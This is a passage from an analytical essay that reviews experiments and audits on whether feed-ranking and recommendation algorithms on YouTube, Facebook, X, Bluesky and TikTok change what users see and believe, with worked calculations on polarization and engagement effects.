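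For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues followed 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, using a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video. They used lists compiled by other researchers and monitoring groups to identify "extremist" channels, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke, and milder "alternative" ones. Only 6% of participants watched any extremist video, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 85% of the views of extremist channels and 93% of the views of alternative ones. About half the views followed a visit to another site rather than a YouTube page.

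Many participants had also answered questions about sexism in a 2018 survey, before their viewing was recorded. Chen and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and a person with the highest score for 383 minutes.

The researchers counted a video visit as a rabbit hole if it met four conditions: the viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, the video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before it, the viewer did not subscribe to that channel, and the viewer did not subscribe to any other channel of that type. Visits that met the first condition made up 0.17% of all video visits and came from 7.3% of participants. Visits that met all four made up 0.01% of all video visits and came from 3.0% of participants.

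Whether 3% is small depends on what one is worried about. Three percent of American adults would be more than seven million people in a few months, although many of them may have clicked once and left. Under the last two conditions, someone who subscribed in 2017 because YouTube kept suggesting the channel would also count in 2020 as having sought it out.

**Bots that share a history.** Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to measure what the recommender adds for a particular kind of viewer. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of them consumers of far-right videos, and gave each history to four automated accounts. All four watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about each. Then one account went on to the next 60 videos that the real person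 had watched, while the others obeyed a rule, such as always playing the top suggestion or picking at random from the homepage. The researchers define preference as a difference:

$$\text{preference} = \text{partisanship of the user's path} - \text{partisanship of the rule's path}$$

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

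So a viewer who let YouTube choose would not have moved towards the extremes. But calling the rest "preference" overstates its role, because the real person chose videos with YouTube's recommendations on the screen. Suppose a sidebar lists ten videos, three of them far-right, and the user always clicks on a far-right one. An account that picks at random watches far-right videos 30% of the time and the user 100%, so the recommender counts as a moderating influence, even if it supplied every far-right video the user saw. A bot also has no opinions to change. The second experiment shows that YouTube soon stops recommending videos that match an old taste once the viewing changes, but that doesn't help a person who keeps watching the same kind of video.

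### When researchers alter the recommendations

Browsing records and studies that use bots provide evidence about attention. To learn about effects on opinions, researchers have to change what people see and then ask them what they think.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 participants. In three of the experiments, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. Participants were randomly assigned either slanted lists, in which three suggestions took the same side as the previous video and one opposed it, or balanced lists, with two suggestions on each side. Everyone chose freely from their lists, and because the lists were assigned at random,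 any difference between the groups must come from the lists.

The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberal videos' share of what people watched rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), almost every effect was indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where conservatives shifted by 0.03 and moderates whose opening video was conservative shifted by 0.05.

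The treatment was mild, however. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 12 percentage points amounts to about half a video per person. That is unlikely to change many minds about gun control, whatever effect recommender systems might have over a year.

The fourth experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which they did not choose and which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates' views did shift modestly depending on which side the videos took, so the survey could detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues also doubt that YouTube's recommendations become much more extreme in practice. In the real recommendations they collected, the videos recommended after extreme ones were slightly milder. They cite an audit by Haroon and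 colleagues, which used 100,000 automated accounts and found that extremity increased only slightly along chains of recommendations.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook users fewer posts from their own political side for three months around the 2020 presidential election. The experiment was part of a joint project with Meta, Facebook's owner, that also tested chronological feeds. Meta staff worked on the study, but the lead academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

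The researchers first found that the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Then, for a random half of 23,377 volunteers, the researchers pushed everything from like-minded sources down the feed, as hard as they could without leaving some people's feeds almost empty.

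The like-minded share of what people saw fell to 36.2% in the treated group, compared with 53.7% in the control group. On a typical day that meant 92 like-minded items instead of 143. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement material came from sources with no clear leaning. People in the treated group also reacted to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, as one would expect if they wanted such posts.

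None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The measures included affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in claims that favoured one's own party. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero. On a feeling thermometer with an SD of 25 degrees, 0.03 SD is less than one degree. The eighth estimate, for votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056 SD and less precise.

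Nyhan and colleagues suggest why such a large change in the feed had so little effect. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw. If they were equally common among the 51 like-minded items removed each day, the treated group lost three or four political posts a day from its own side, during an election that people also heard about on television and in conversation. The researchers add that persuasion is difficult and that its effects tend to be small and to fade. The result is therefore good evidence that reducing like-minded content won't cure polarization, but weaker evidence that such content never contributed to it, since people may stay hostile after they stop seeing what made them hostile. The team tested a reduction rather than an increase for ethical reasons, and says that the two may not have equal and opposite effects.

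### Users who train their feeds

People don't only pick from what a feed offers. Some of them click with the next set of recommendations in mind.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, used a music player and 750 participants to test whether people change their behaviour to suit how a recommender learns. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study was about learning people's tastes in music. After a warm-up session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the software learned. People who read that it mainly counted likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly counted listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, and participants who only wanted to please the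 experimenters would have had no reason to respond to that promise.

Nearly half the participants reported steering their feeds in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of the same, browsed in private mode, or kept separate accounts for different moods. In a survey of 100 users reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organized to boost books by marginalized authors. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a campaign by users with mainstream tastes improves recommendations for a minority whose tastes the system would otherwise fail to learn.

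Deliberate steering fits the picture of users as active choosers and is hard to reconcile with Pariser's idea of a bubble that people don't notice. But it also undermines the assumption, shared by most of the YouTube research and the companies, that what people watch shows what they want. If someone skips a song she loves because playing it would change her recommendations too much, her listening history suggests a dislike she doesn't have. The system has also influenced her behaviour, though that is a long way from changing her political opinions.

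### Exaggerated harms and a willing fringe

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature*, Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, Duncan Watts and two colleagues dispute three common beliefs: that the average person sees a lot of false or inflammatory material, that algorithms are largely responsible for this, and that social media is a main cause of broader problems such as polarization. They read the research as showing that exposure is low on average and mostly confined to a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek out such material.

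Budak and colleagues still want companies to answer for what they serve to that fringe, where consumption is highest and real-world harm most likely. They also warn that there is little research outside the United States and Western Europe. They produced much of the evidence they review: Nyhan worked on both the browser-extension study and the Facebook experiment, and Watts on both of the Hosseinmardi papers. The results are therefore less independent than a reader might assume from the number of publications, though that is no reason to distrust them.

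A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. The smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.019 standard deviations (SD). If the feed had moved one user in a hundred by a full SD and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would have been 0.01 SD, too small to detect. They checked whether effects varied with ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and previous exposure, and none of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests. But such checks only work if the vulnerable people share a trait that the researchers measured. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a small, highly susceptible group.

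The bot study is the best evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing the heaviest far-right viewers toward more extreme videos in 2023. The researchers looked specifically at those viewers and found that YouTube's suggestions were milder than what they watched. The study can't show how the videos affected them.

Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, but the worry about feeds is about years of use. The researchers reply that 23 minutes is long for this kind of work. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in one leading journal, found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and point out that some of these brief treatments changed political attitudes. This suggests that a short treatment can change attitudes, but it doesn't address the theory that small effects build up. Nyhan and colleagues' three-month experiment on Facebook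 is a better test of that theory. They found that the effect was no different for people who had joined Facebook recently, though they also say that their design can't capture the effect of years of use.

A taste that looks like the user's own may come from earlier recommendations. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to their own study, noting that susceptible viewers may already have been radicalized by the time YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline material. YouTube reported that the changes halved the time people spent watching such material through recommendations. If that figure is right, the old system had been sending the material a good deal of its audience.

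Defenders of this view can point to the earlier panel study, which covered the three years before the change and found no drift within sessions. They can also point out that the same viewers visited far-right sites outside YouTube. Liu and colleagues also made their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones, partly to avoid the problem. I don't think any of this settles where the tastes came from. A person who discovered the far right through YouTube in 2015 would have entered the panel in 2016 with a stable taste for it, both on YouTube and elsewhere.

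TikTok raises the same doubt about the present. Its app starts playing videos without waiting for a choice, so users do less of the selecting. *Normalizing toxicity*, an article from November 2025, reports on test accounts that imitated four types of young user. In five days, misogynistic content on their "For You" pages rose from 13% to 56%. The increase was steepest for the accounts that emphasized loneliness or radicalism, while on the other two, softer material began to replace the openly misogynistic videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' objection to such audits applies here, because without a comparison nobody can tell what a lonely teenager would have found for himself. Still, a fourfold rise in five days is very different from the moderating effect found in the YouTube study, and nobody has yet run the matching comparison on TikTok.

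The Facebook experiment changed the feeds of about 12,000 people and left everyone else's in the country alone, so it is open to Narayanan's objection that comparing individuals can't detect a change that reaches both groups, such as angrier political talk in general. Liu and colleagues concede a version of this point about their own study, which treated the supply of YouTube videos as fixed even though what people produce depends partly on what gets watched.

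Hosseinmardi and colleagues respond that the problem is the supply of extreme material and the demand for it, which may extend beyond any one platform. They cite the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, which had little effect on how much conspiracy content people consumed because its users found similar material on other sites. This is good evidence that demand can survive the loss of a platform, but it doesn't show how far years of ranked feeds had helped create that demand.

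## The view that feeds change what a whole public sees and thinks normal

Hosseinmardi and colleagues blame the supply of extreme material and the demand for it, which leaves open where the supply comes from. David Clementson, a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) that ranking helps to create it. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" in which some messages win attention, the people who post learn which ones, and the stock of messages available to everyone gradually changes. If he is right, a feed could change public debate a great deal even if researchers who move one person to a different feed can measure almost no effect on that person.

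Clementson starts from experiments that seem to contradict each other. Changing Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election altered what people saw, but several political attitudes didn't measurably change over three months. On X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the algorithmic feed shifted some opinions. Clementson thinks persuasion varies between platforms, populations and moments, and that the supply of information can be seriously harmed even when results on persuasion are mixed.

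This reconciliation is weaker than it may sound, because the supply argument doesn't predict that X would change opinions and Facebook wouldn't. It implies that neither experiment measured the effect that worries Clementson. That may well be true, but the argument is compatible with either result, so it needs separate evidence.

### From ranking to imitation and back

The proposed mechanism is a loop. Ranking gives some posts a larger audience, which brings their authors likes, followers and sometimes money. Those authors write more of the same, and others copy them. The software then has a different pool of posts to rank, and it learns from how people react to them.

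Posters try to learn what the ranking rewards. After X released new code in January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) advised readers to leave hooks that invite replies and to be "slightly contrarian". X also pays some users a share of its revenue. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, the company stopped paying for replies unless the replies themselves appeared in people's home timelines. Neither example shows how much the average post has changed. Narayanan comes closer in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, reporting that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention.

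Narayanan's objection, that experiments on individual users miss changes that reach everyone, is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose, for instance, that a tenth of all posts are angry, and the ranking gives an angry post twice the audience of a calm one. If *s* is the angry share of what people write, the angry share of what an algorithmic feed shows is

$$a = \frac{2s}{2s + (1-s)} = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

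If 10% of the posts people write are angry, 18% of the posts in the algorithmic feed are angry. Suppose writers slowly imitate what they see, so that each month the angry share of new posts moves a tenth of the way toward the angry share of the feed. After a year, 23% of new posts are angry, and so are 38% of the posts in the algorithmic feed.

If a researcher then gives a few hundred people a chronological feed, 23% of the posts they see will be angry instead of 38%, and the researcher will estimate the effect of ranking at about 15 percentage points. But if nobody's feed had ever been ranked, only 10% of the posts they saw would have been angry, so the full effect is 28 points and the experiment misses almost half of it.

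The size of the hidden part depends on how much writers imitate what gets rewarded. If they ignore the rewards, *s* stays at 10% and the experiment misses nothing. The example also assumes that readers never tire of anger. If they did, the reward for it would fall.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

In the best-known experiment on a whole population's choices, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website, MusicLab, with 48 pop songs by unknown bands (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Each person chose songs to play, rated them from one to five stars, and could then download them.

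The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where participants could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started at zero downloads in every world, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

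They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, shuffled for each person. In the second, participants who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, a crude popularity ranking.

Download counts made success more unequal. In both versions, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and unpopular songs took a smaller share. Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this by comparing each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds, then averaging the differences over all 28 pairs and all 48 songs. For example, a song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another differs by 8 points for that pair. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second version, which showed the songs in a ranked column.

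Quality still mattered, as measured by a song's share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The influence on each person was strikingly weak. Participants could ignore the counts and listen to anything they liked, and a study of individuals would have found only a mild tendency to try popular songs. But these small tendencies built on one another, producing the kind of collective effect the third view describes. A song could be a hit in one world and a flop in another with the same kind of listeners.

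Salganik and colleagues think social influence is far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and conversations between friends. But a download is free and reveals little about a person's convictions. The ranked column also made popular songs easier to find, so its effect may be partly due to convenience rather than deference to other people's taste. MusicLab shows that visible popularity can change which items succeed, but it doesn't test whether success changes what people make, because no bands were writing new songs to suit the charts.

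### What engagement ranking promotes

The loop would have little effect if ranking showed people a fair sample of what others post. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does, using data from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed, covering the page so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in a shuffled order.

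The table gives the difference between the algorithmic feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome, as judged by the user | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anxiety the author expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness the author expressed | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the user's opposing party | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about the opposing party after reading | −0.17 |
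| User's feelings about their own party after reading | +0.08 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD means a random tweet from the algorithmic feed would be rated angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63 times in 100. Users may misread an author's mood, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were broadly similar.

Comparing the feed with tweets from followed accounts doesn't rule out the second view, that people see what they would have chosen. A user might enjoy the angriest tweets from the accounts she follows and have no way to ask for more of them. So Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship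 and hostility, though possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's own politics.

These answers conflict with users' behaviour, since Twitter's own trials had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. Milli and colleagues published the final version of the audit in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

The drop of 0.17 SD in feelings about the other party is much larger than anything Nyhan and colleagues found on Facebook. But Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading each political tweet, while the Facebook team surveyed attitudes over an election campaign. Someone can feel briefly angry at Republicans many times a day and still give them the same rating in November. The audit is strong evidence that Twitter's ranking promoted divisive material in 2023, but we can learn little from it about lasting attitudes. If the loop is real, the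 audit understates the effect of ranking, because the chronological tweets came from people who had been writing for a ranked feed for years.

**Replies as the source of the conflict.** *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users and their personal values, suggests why this happens. The researchers collected feeds in September and October 2024 from a sample balanced to match the US population by ethnicity, gender and party. The accounts people followed and the posts they liked mostly matched their values. But in an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers explain that people often reply to posts that clash with their values, and that X's algorithm learns most strongly from replies.

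Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the published weights could still give them a large share of the total score. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the other interactions were likes. Under the 2023 formula, 100 interactions would contribute 6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 points from replies and 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6 from likes, so replies would supply two thirds of the total. With the reply weight of 5 that X published in August 2026, they would supply 42%.

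Epstein and colleagues observed feeds without changing them, so they can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but separate research supports the idea. *The confrontation effect revealed* (Dolan, 2024) describes work by Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz, who found that people engage more with posts that challenge their politics than with posts that affirm them, and that outrage drives this.

The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. Epstein told 404 Media that another reason might be that X has more right-wing content. X's algorithm was most likely to promote posts about tradition, rules and public safety, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others or protecting nature, which fits either explanation.

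The finding also raises a problem for Li and Gao, who treat replies as a sign of thought. They propose holding back a post until the model predicts it will get enough replies and quotes. In their simulation, this moved exposure away from low-credibility sites without reducing engagement. But a post would easily pass this test if people replied because they couldn't stand it.

X's feed has changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, or posts written to provoke. He said that in July X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and that this had cut ragebait about tenfold.

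### What users think other people approve of

People use feeds to judge what other people are like, and this could matter even if nobody's own opinions change. Someone who thinks most of her party enjoys insulting the other side may join in, or keep quiet about disagreeing. The Conversation's *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other* sets out a theory of how ranking misleads people about others. Humans pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral or emotional, or that concerns their own group, a habit that was useful in small communities. A feed ranked by predicted engagement will show them a lot of this information, and people who treat the feed as a fair sample will misjudge everyone else.

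Even without a ranking algorithm, feeds overrepresent the people who post most. Suppose that 5 users in 100 each write ten hostile posts a day, and the other 95 each write one mild post. A chronological feed of all their posts contains 50 hostile posts and 95 mild ones, so 34% of it is hostile. If ranking doubles the audience of hostile posts, they make up 51% of what users see. A reader who assumed that every post came from a different person would then think half the community was hostile, when only 5% is. In this example, most of the error comes from a few people posting so much.

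William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues tested the theory on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Northwestern University (2026) gives the sample as 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who were active on the network during the 2024 presidential election. For eight weeks, each participant used one of three feeds, assigned at random:

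- One ranked posts by predicted engagement, in imitation of the large platforms.
- A chronological feed served as the control.
- The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of politically extreme users who post a great deal.

The experiment was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before there were any results. This makes it harder to hide a disappointing finding.

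*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports the experiment. According to a summary of the paper, the researchers used language models to classify about 20 million posts, looking for content about conflict between groups, moral judgement or emotion. The engagement feed contained 5.1% more of this content than the chronological feed before the election and 23.1% more afterwards. It also contained 13% to 17% more toxic content. After the election, it contained up to 79.2% more moral outrage and up to 57.3% more political content. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* puts the largest increases before the election at roughly 37%.

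Weekly surveys asked participants what they thought other users did and approved of. People with the engagement feed were about 5 scale points less accurate about what others approved of. This supports the theory, but the direction of the error does not, because participants underestimated how tolerant their peers were of toxic political content. Someone who took a toxic feed for a fair sample should overestimate that tolerance. This is speculative, but people who see a lot of moral outrage may conclude that everyone disapproves of everything.

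After the election, people with the engagement feed also perceived about 4.5 points more dislike of the opposing party and about 3.5 points more dislike of their own. They enjoyed Bluesky less.

Their political opinions did not become detectably more extreme. Brady and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.2 SD, about ten times the smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect on Facebook. An effect of 0.1 SD on opinions could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the third view predicts roughly this result after eight weeks, with changes in what people perceive but no visible change in what they believe.

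Neither alternative feed significantly changed how much participants themselves engaged with toxic or divisive posts, which gives less support to the imitation step. The researchers could rule out large effects but not small ones. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the top 5% accounted for 75% of such engagement, so most people had no habit to change. The experiment also barely changed the rewards for writing, because a participant who posted something furious still had an audience mainly of people outside the study.

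The third feed contained 6% to 7% less divisive content than the engagement feed and improved people's judgement of what others approved of, but it didn't significantly reduce animosity. Brady said in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out users' voices, but the summary also lists filters that reduced toxicity and promoted constructive dialogue. If the feed used those filters, some of the drop in toxic content came directly from them.

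### When one reader's clicks set the next reader's list

In Brady's experiment, the participants' reactions could barely affect what other users saw. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied that effect in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They built a news site where each person clicks on an article and can then "highlight" it, which is much like sharing it. The site updates its ranking of the articles before the next person arrives.

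Each article and reader has a political position from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). When someone clicks on an article, its popularity within that reader's political group rises by 1, or by 1 + η if the reader also highlights it. Its popularity within each other group rises by that amount multiplied by 1 − λ. Everyone sees the same ranking when λ is 0, while the left, centre and right each get their own when λ is 1.

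The reward for highlighting matters because people with extreme views highlight more. Suppose 90 readers click on a moderate article and 5 of them highlight it, while 10 click on an extreme article and 6 highlight it. By clicks alone, the moderate article leads 90 to 10. With η at 100, the highest value the researchers used, the extreme article leads 610 to 590. Moderate readers then find it near the top of their list, and some click on it because of its position. This reversal depends on the size of the reward. If a highlighted click counted 27 times as much as a plain one, the ratio of a reply to a like in Twitter's 2023 formula, the moderate article would still lead 220 to 166.

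D'Ignazi and colleagues measured how real people click and highlight, then ran 1,000 simulations of 250 readers for each setting. In the simulations, rewarding engagement and personalizing the rankings led readers to more extreme and more polarized news across a wide range of settings. An experiment with human participants supported this prediction, but it only compared both features at full strength with neither, so only the simulations can separate their effects. The researchers measured what people read, not what they believed. They also used a fixed set of articles, so nobody could write a new one to climb the ranking.

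### What a test of whole communities would need

Field research now covers the first link in the loop well. Milli and colleagues on Twitter and Brady and colleagues on Bluesky both found that engagement ranking promotes angry and divisive posts. The evidence for an effect on perceived norms comes mainly from one field experiment, which had an awkward result about the direction of the effect. Narayanan's example of the politicians supports the claim that rewards change what people write, but politicians may also have become ruder because politics did. No study here follows the whole loop on a live platform, from a change in ranking to a change in what people write and then to a change in the posts available to rank.

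Some evidence points the other way. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) combined records of people's online activity with two large panel surveys, one around the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not linked to a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Clementson could answer that misinformation also reaches light users through friends and television. But heavy users should usually see more of it, so the finding is at least some evidence against a large effect on factual beliefs.

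A direct test would randomize communities instead of individuals. Researchers would give everyone in some communities a feed ranked by engagement and everyone in others a chronological one, wait long enough for writers to adjust, and then compare both what people post and what they think. The communities would have to be fairly separate, because writers with several audiences would carry habits from one to another.

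Such a test needs far more people, because members of a community influence one another and so provide less independent information. Statisticians express this as a design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of people in each community and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 people per community and ρ at only 0.02, the design effect is about 21. Detecting a shift of 0.1 SD would then take about 34,000 people in each group instead of 1,600, or 34 whole communities on each side. MusicLab faced the same difficulty. Its creators needed more than 14,000 participants to get eight worlds in each version.

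Platforms could get some evidence more easily from changes they make anyway. If X's new treatment of replies did cut the reach of ragebait tenfold in July 2026, then under the supply argument people should gradually write less of it, and the decline should show up even in chronological feeds. If they keep writing as much of it, the imitation step is weaker than Clementson supposes.

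## Does turning an algorithmic feed on or off change political opinions?

Nobody has yet switched algorithmic ranking on or off for whole communities, but two large experiments have done so for individual users, with different results. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, three months without the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes. On X in 2023, seven weeks with the algorithm moved some opinions to the right. Both sides of the debate over whether feeds follow existing tastes or change their users can therefore cite an experiment.

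The experiments conflict less than this suggests. Both teams took the algorithm away from people who were used to it, and both found that those people's opinions did not change. Only the X team also gave the algorithm to people who had not been using it, and their opinions did change.

### Three months in date order

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues ran the Meta experiment and published it in *Science* in 2023. It was part of the same project as the experiment that reduced like-minded posts. In August 2020, the researchers invited American adults through notices at the top of their feeds, and more than 20,000 users of each platform took part. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithmic feed.

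According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the team expected a chronological feed to reduce polarization, as well as political knowledge and participation.

The feeds did change. The table gives figures from the research team's own announcement, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Each change is relative to the average share listed beside it.

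| Type of post | Facebook share | Change in date order | Instagram share | Change in date order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Some of these percentages look large because the starting shares are small. An increase of 68.8% takes untrustworthy sources from 2.6% of a Facebook feed to about 4.4%, or fewer than two extra posts in a hundred. Facebook's algorithm was showing people less unreliable material but more uncivil posts, which makes a simple verdict on ranking difficult.

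On Facebook, posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from friends and sources with no strong leaning took their place. The control figures are identical to those in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, so the two studies seem to have shared a control group, and their null results are not fully independent.

People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time a day on the platform than those who kept the algorithm. The volunteers were heavy users to begin with. Those who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time a day on the platform than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. According to Iyer, some of the time people no longer spent on the platform went to TikTok and YouTube.

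None of this significantly changed affective polarization, issue polarization (how far people's policy opinions divide along party lines), political knowledge or participation. A sample this large should reveal effects well below 0.1 standard deviations, so the result suggests that any average effect was small for the people and months studied.

The researchers offered several reasons for this result. Three months may be too short, and the friends of people with chronological feeds still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and shared. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the project, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that the result might have been different over two years, or at a time when television and radio weren't full of election news.

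Other experiments in the project had similar results. Removing all reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and material from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. This again had no significant effect on polarization, but people knew less about the news. The project's newest paper, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, found that most users saw little material from untrustworthy sources and that removing it did not measurably shift beliefs, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The misinformation researcher who wrote the UTS article worries that platforms will use the finding to exonerate themselves.

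Meta's role in the project is a fair reason for caution. Michael Wagner, the academic the project brought in to scrutinize the collaboration, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, but he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

### A control group whose feed changed

The measured effect of removing an algorithm depends on which algorithm the control group has. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook's algorithm changed partway through the experiment by Guess and colleagues. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them.

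Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets over the surrounding year. After 3 November 2020, untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (the table gives the same gap as 68.8% more in the chronological feed). Emergency measures that Meta later withdrew may therefore account for a considerable part of that difference.

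The emergency changes probably don't explain the whole difference between the feeds. If they had reduced untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% for the entire experiment, its usual share would have been 2.6% ÷ 0.76 = 3.4%, still below the chronological feed's 4.4%. In fact, the drop overlapped with only the last seven weeks of the 13-week experiment. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the emergency changes' effect.

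Guess and colleagues defend their study by pointing out that their original paper acknowledged the results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues don't think this is enough, because the control condition changed during the experiment. They also note that researchers register their plans in advance but platforms don't, so a company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its algorithm, though they don't allege that Meta did so.

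Their figures cover what people saw, and they didn't reanalyse opinions. But the criticism limits what we can conclude from the null result on attitudes, because for half the experiment Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm. A comparison with Facebook's feed in an ordinary month might or might not have shown a larger difference.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

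In 2023 every X user could choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without the company's help. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month from the panel of the polling firm YouGov. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one.

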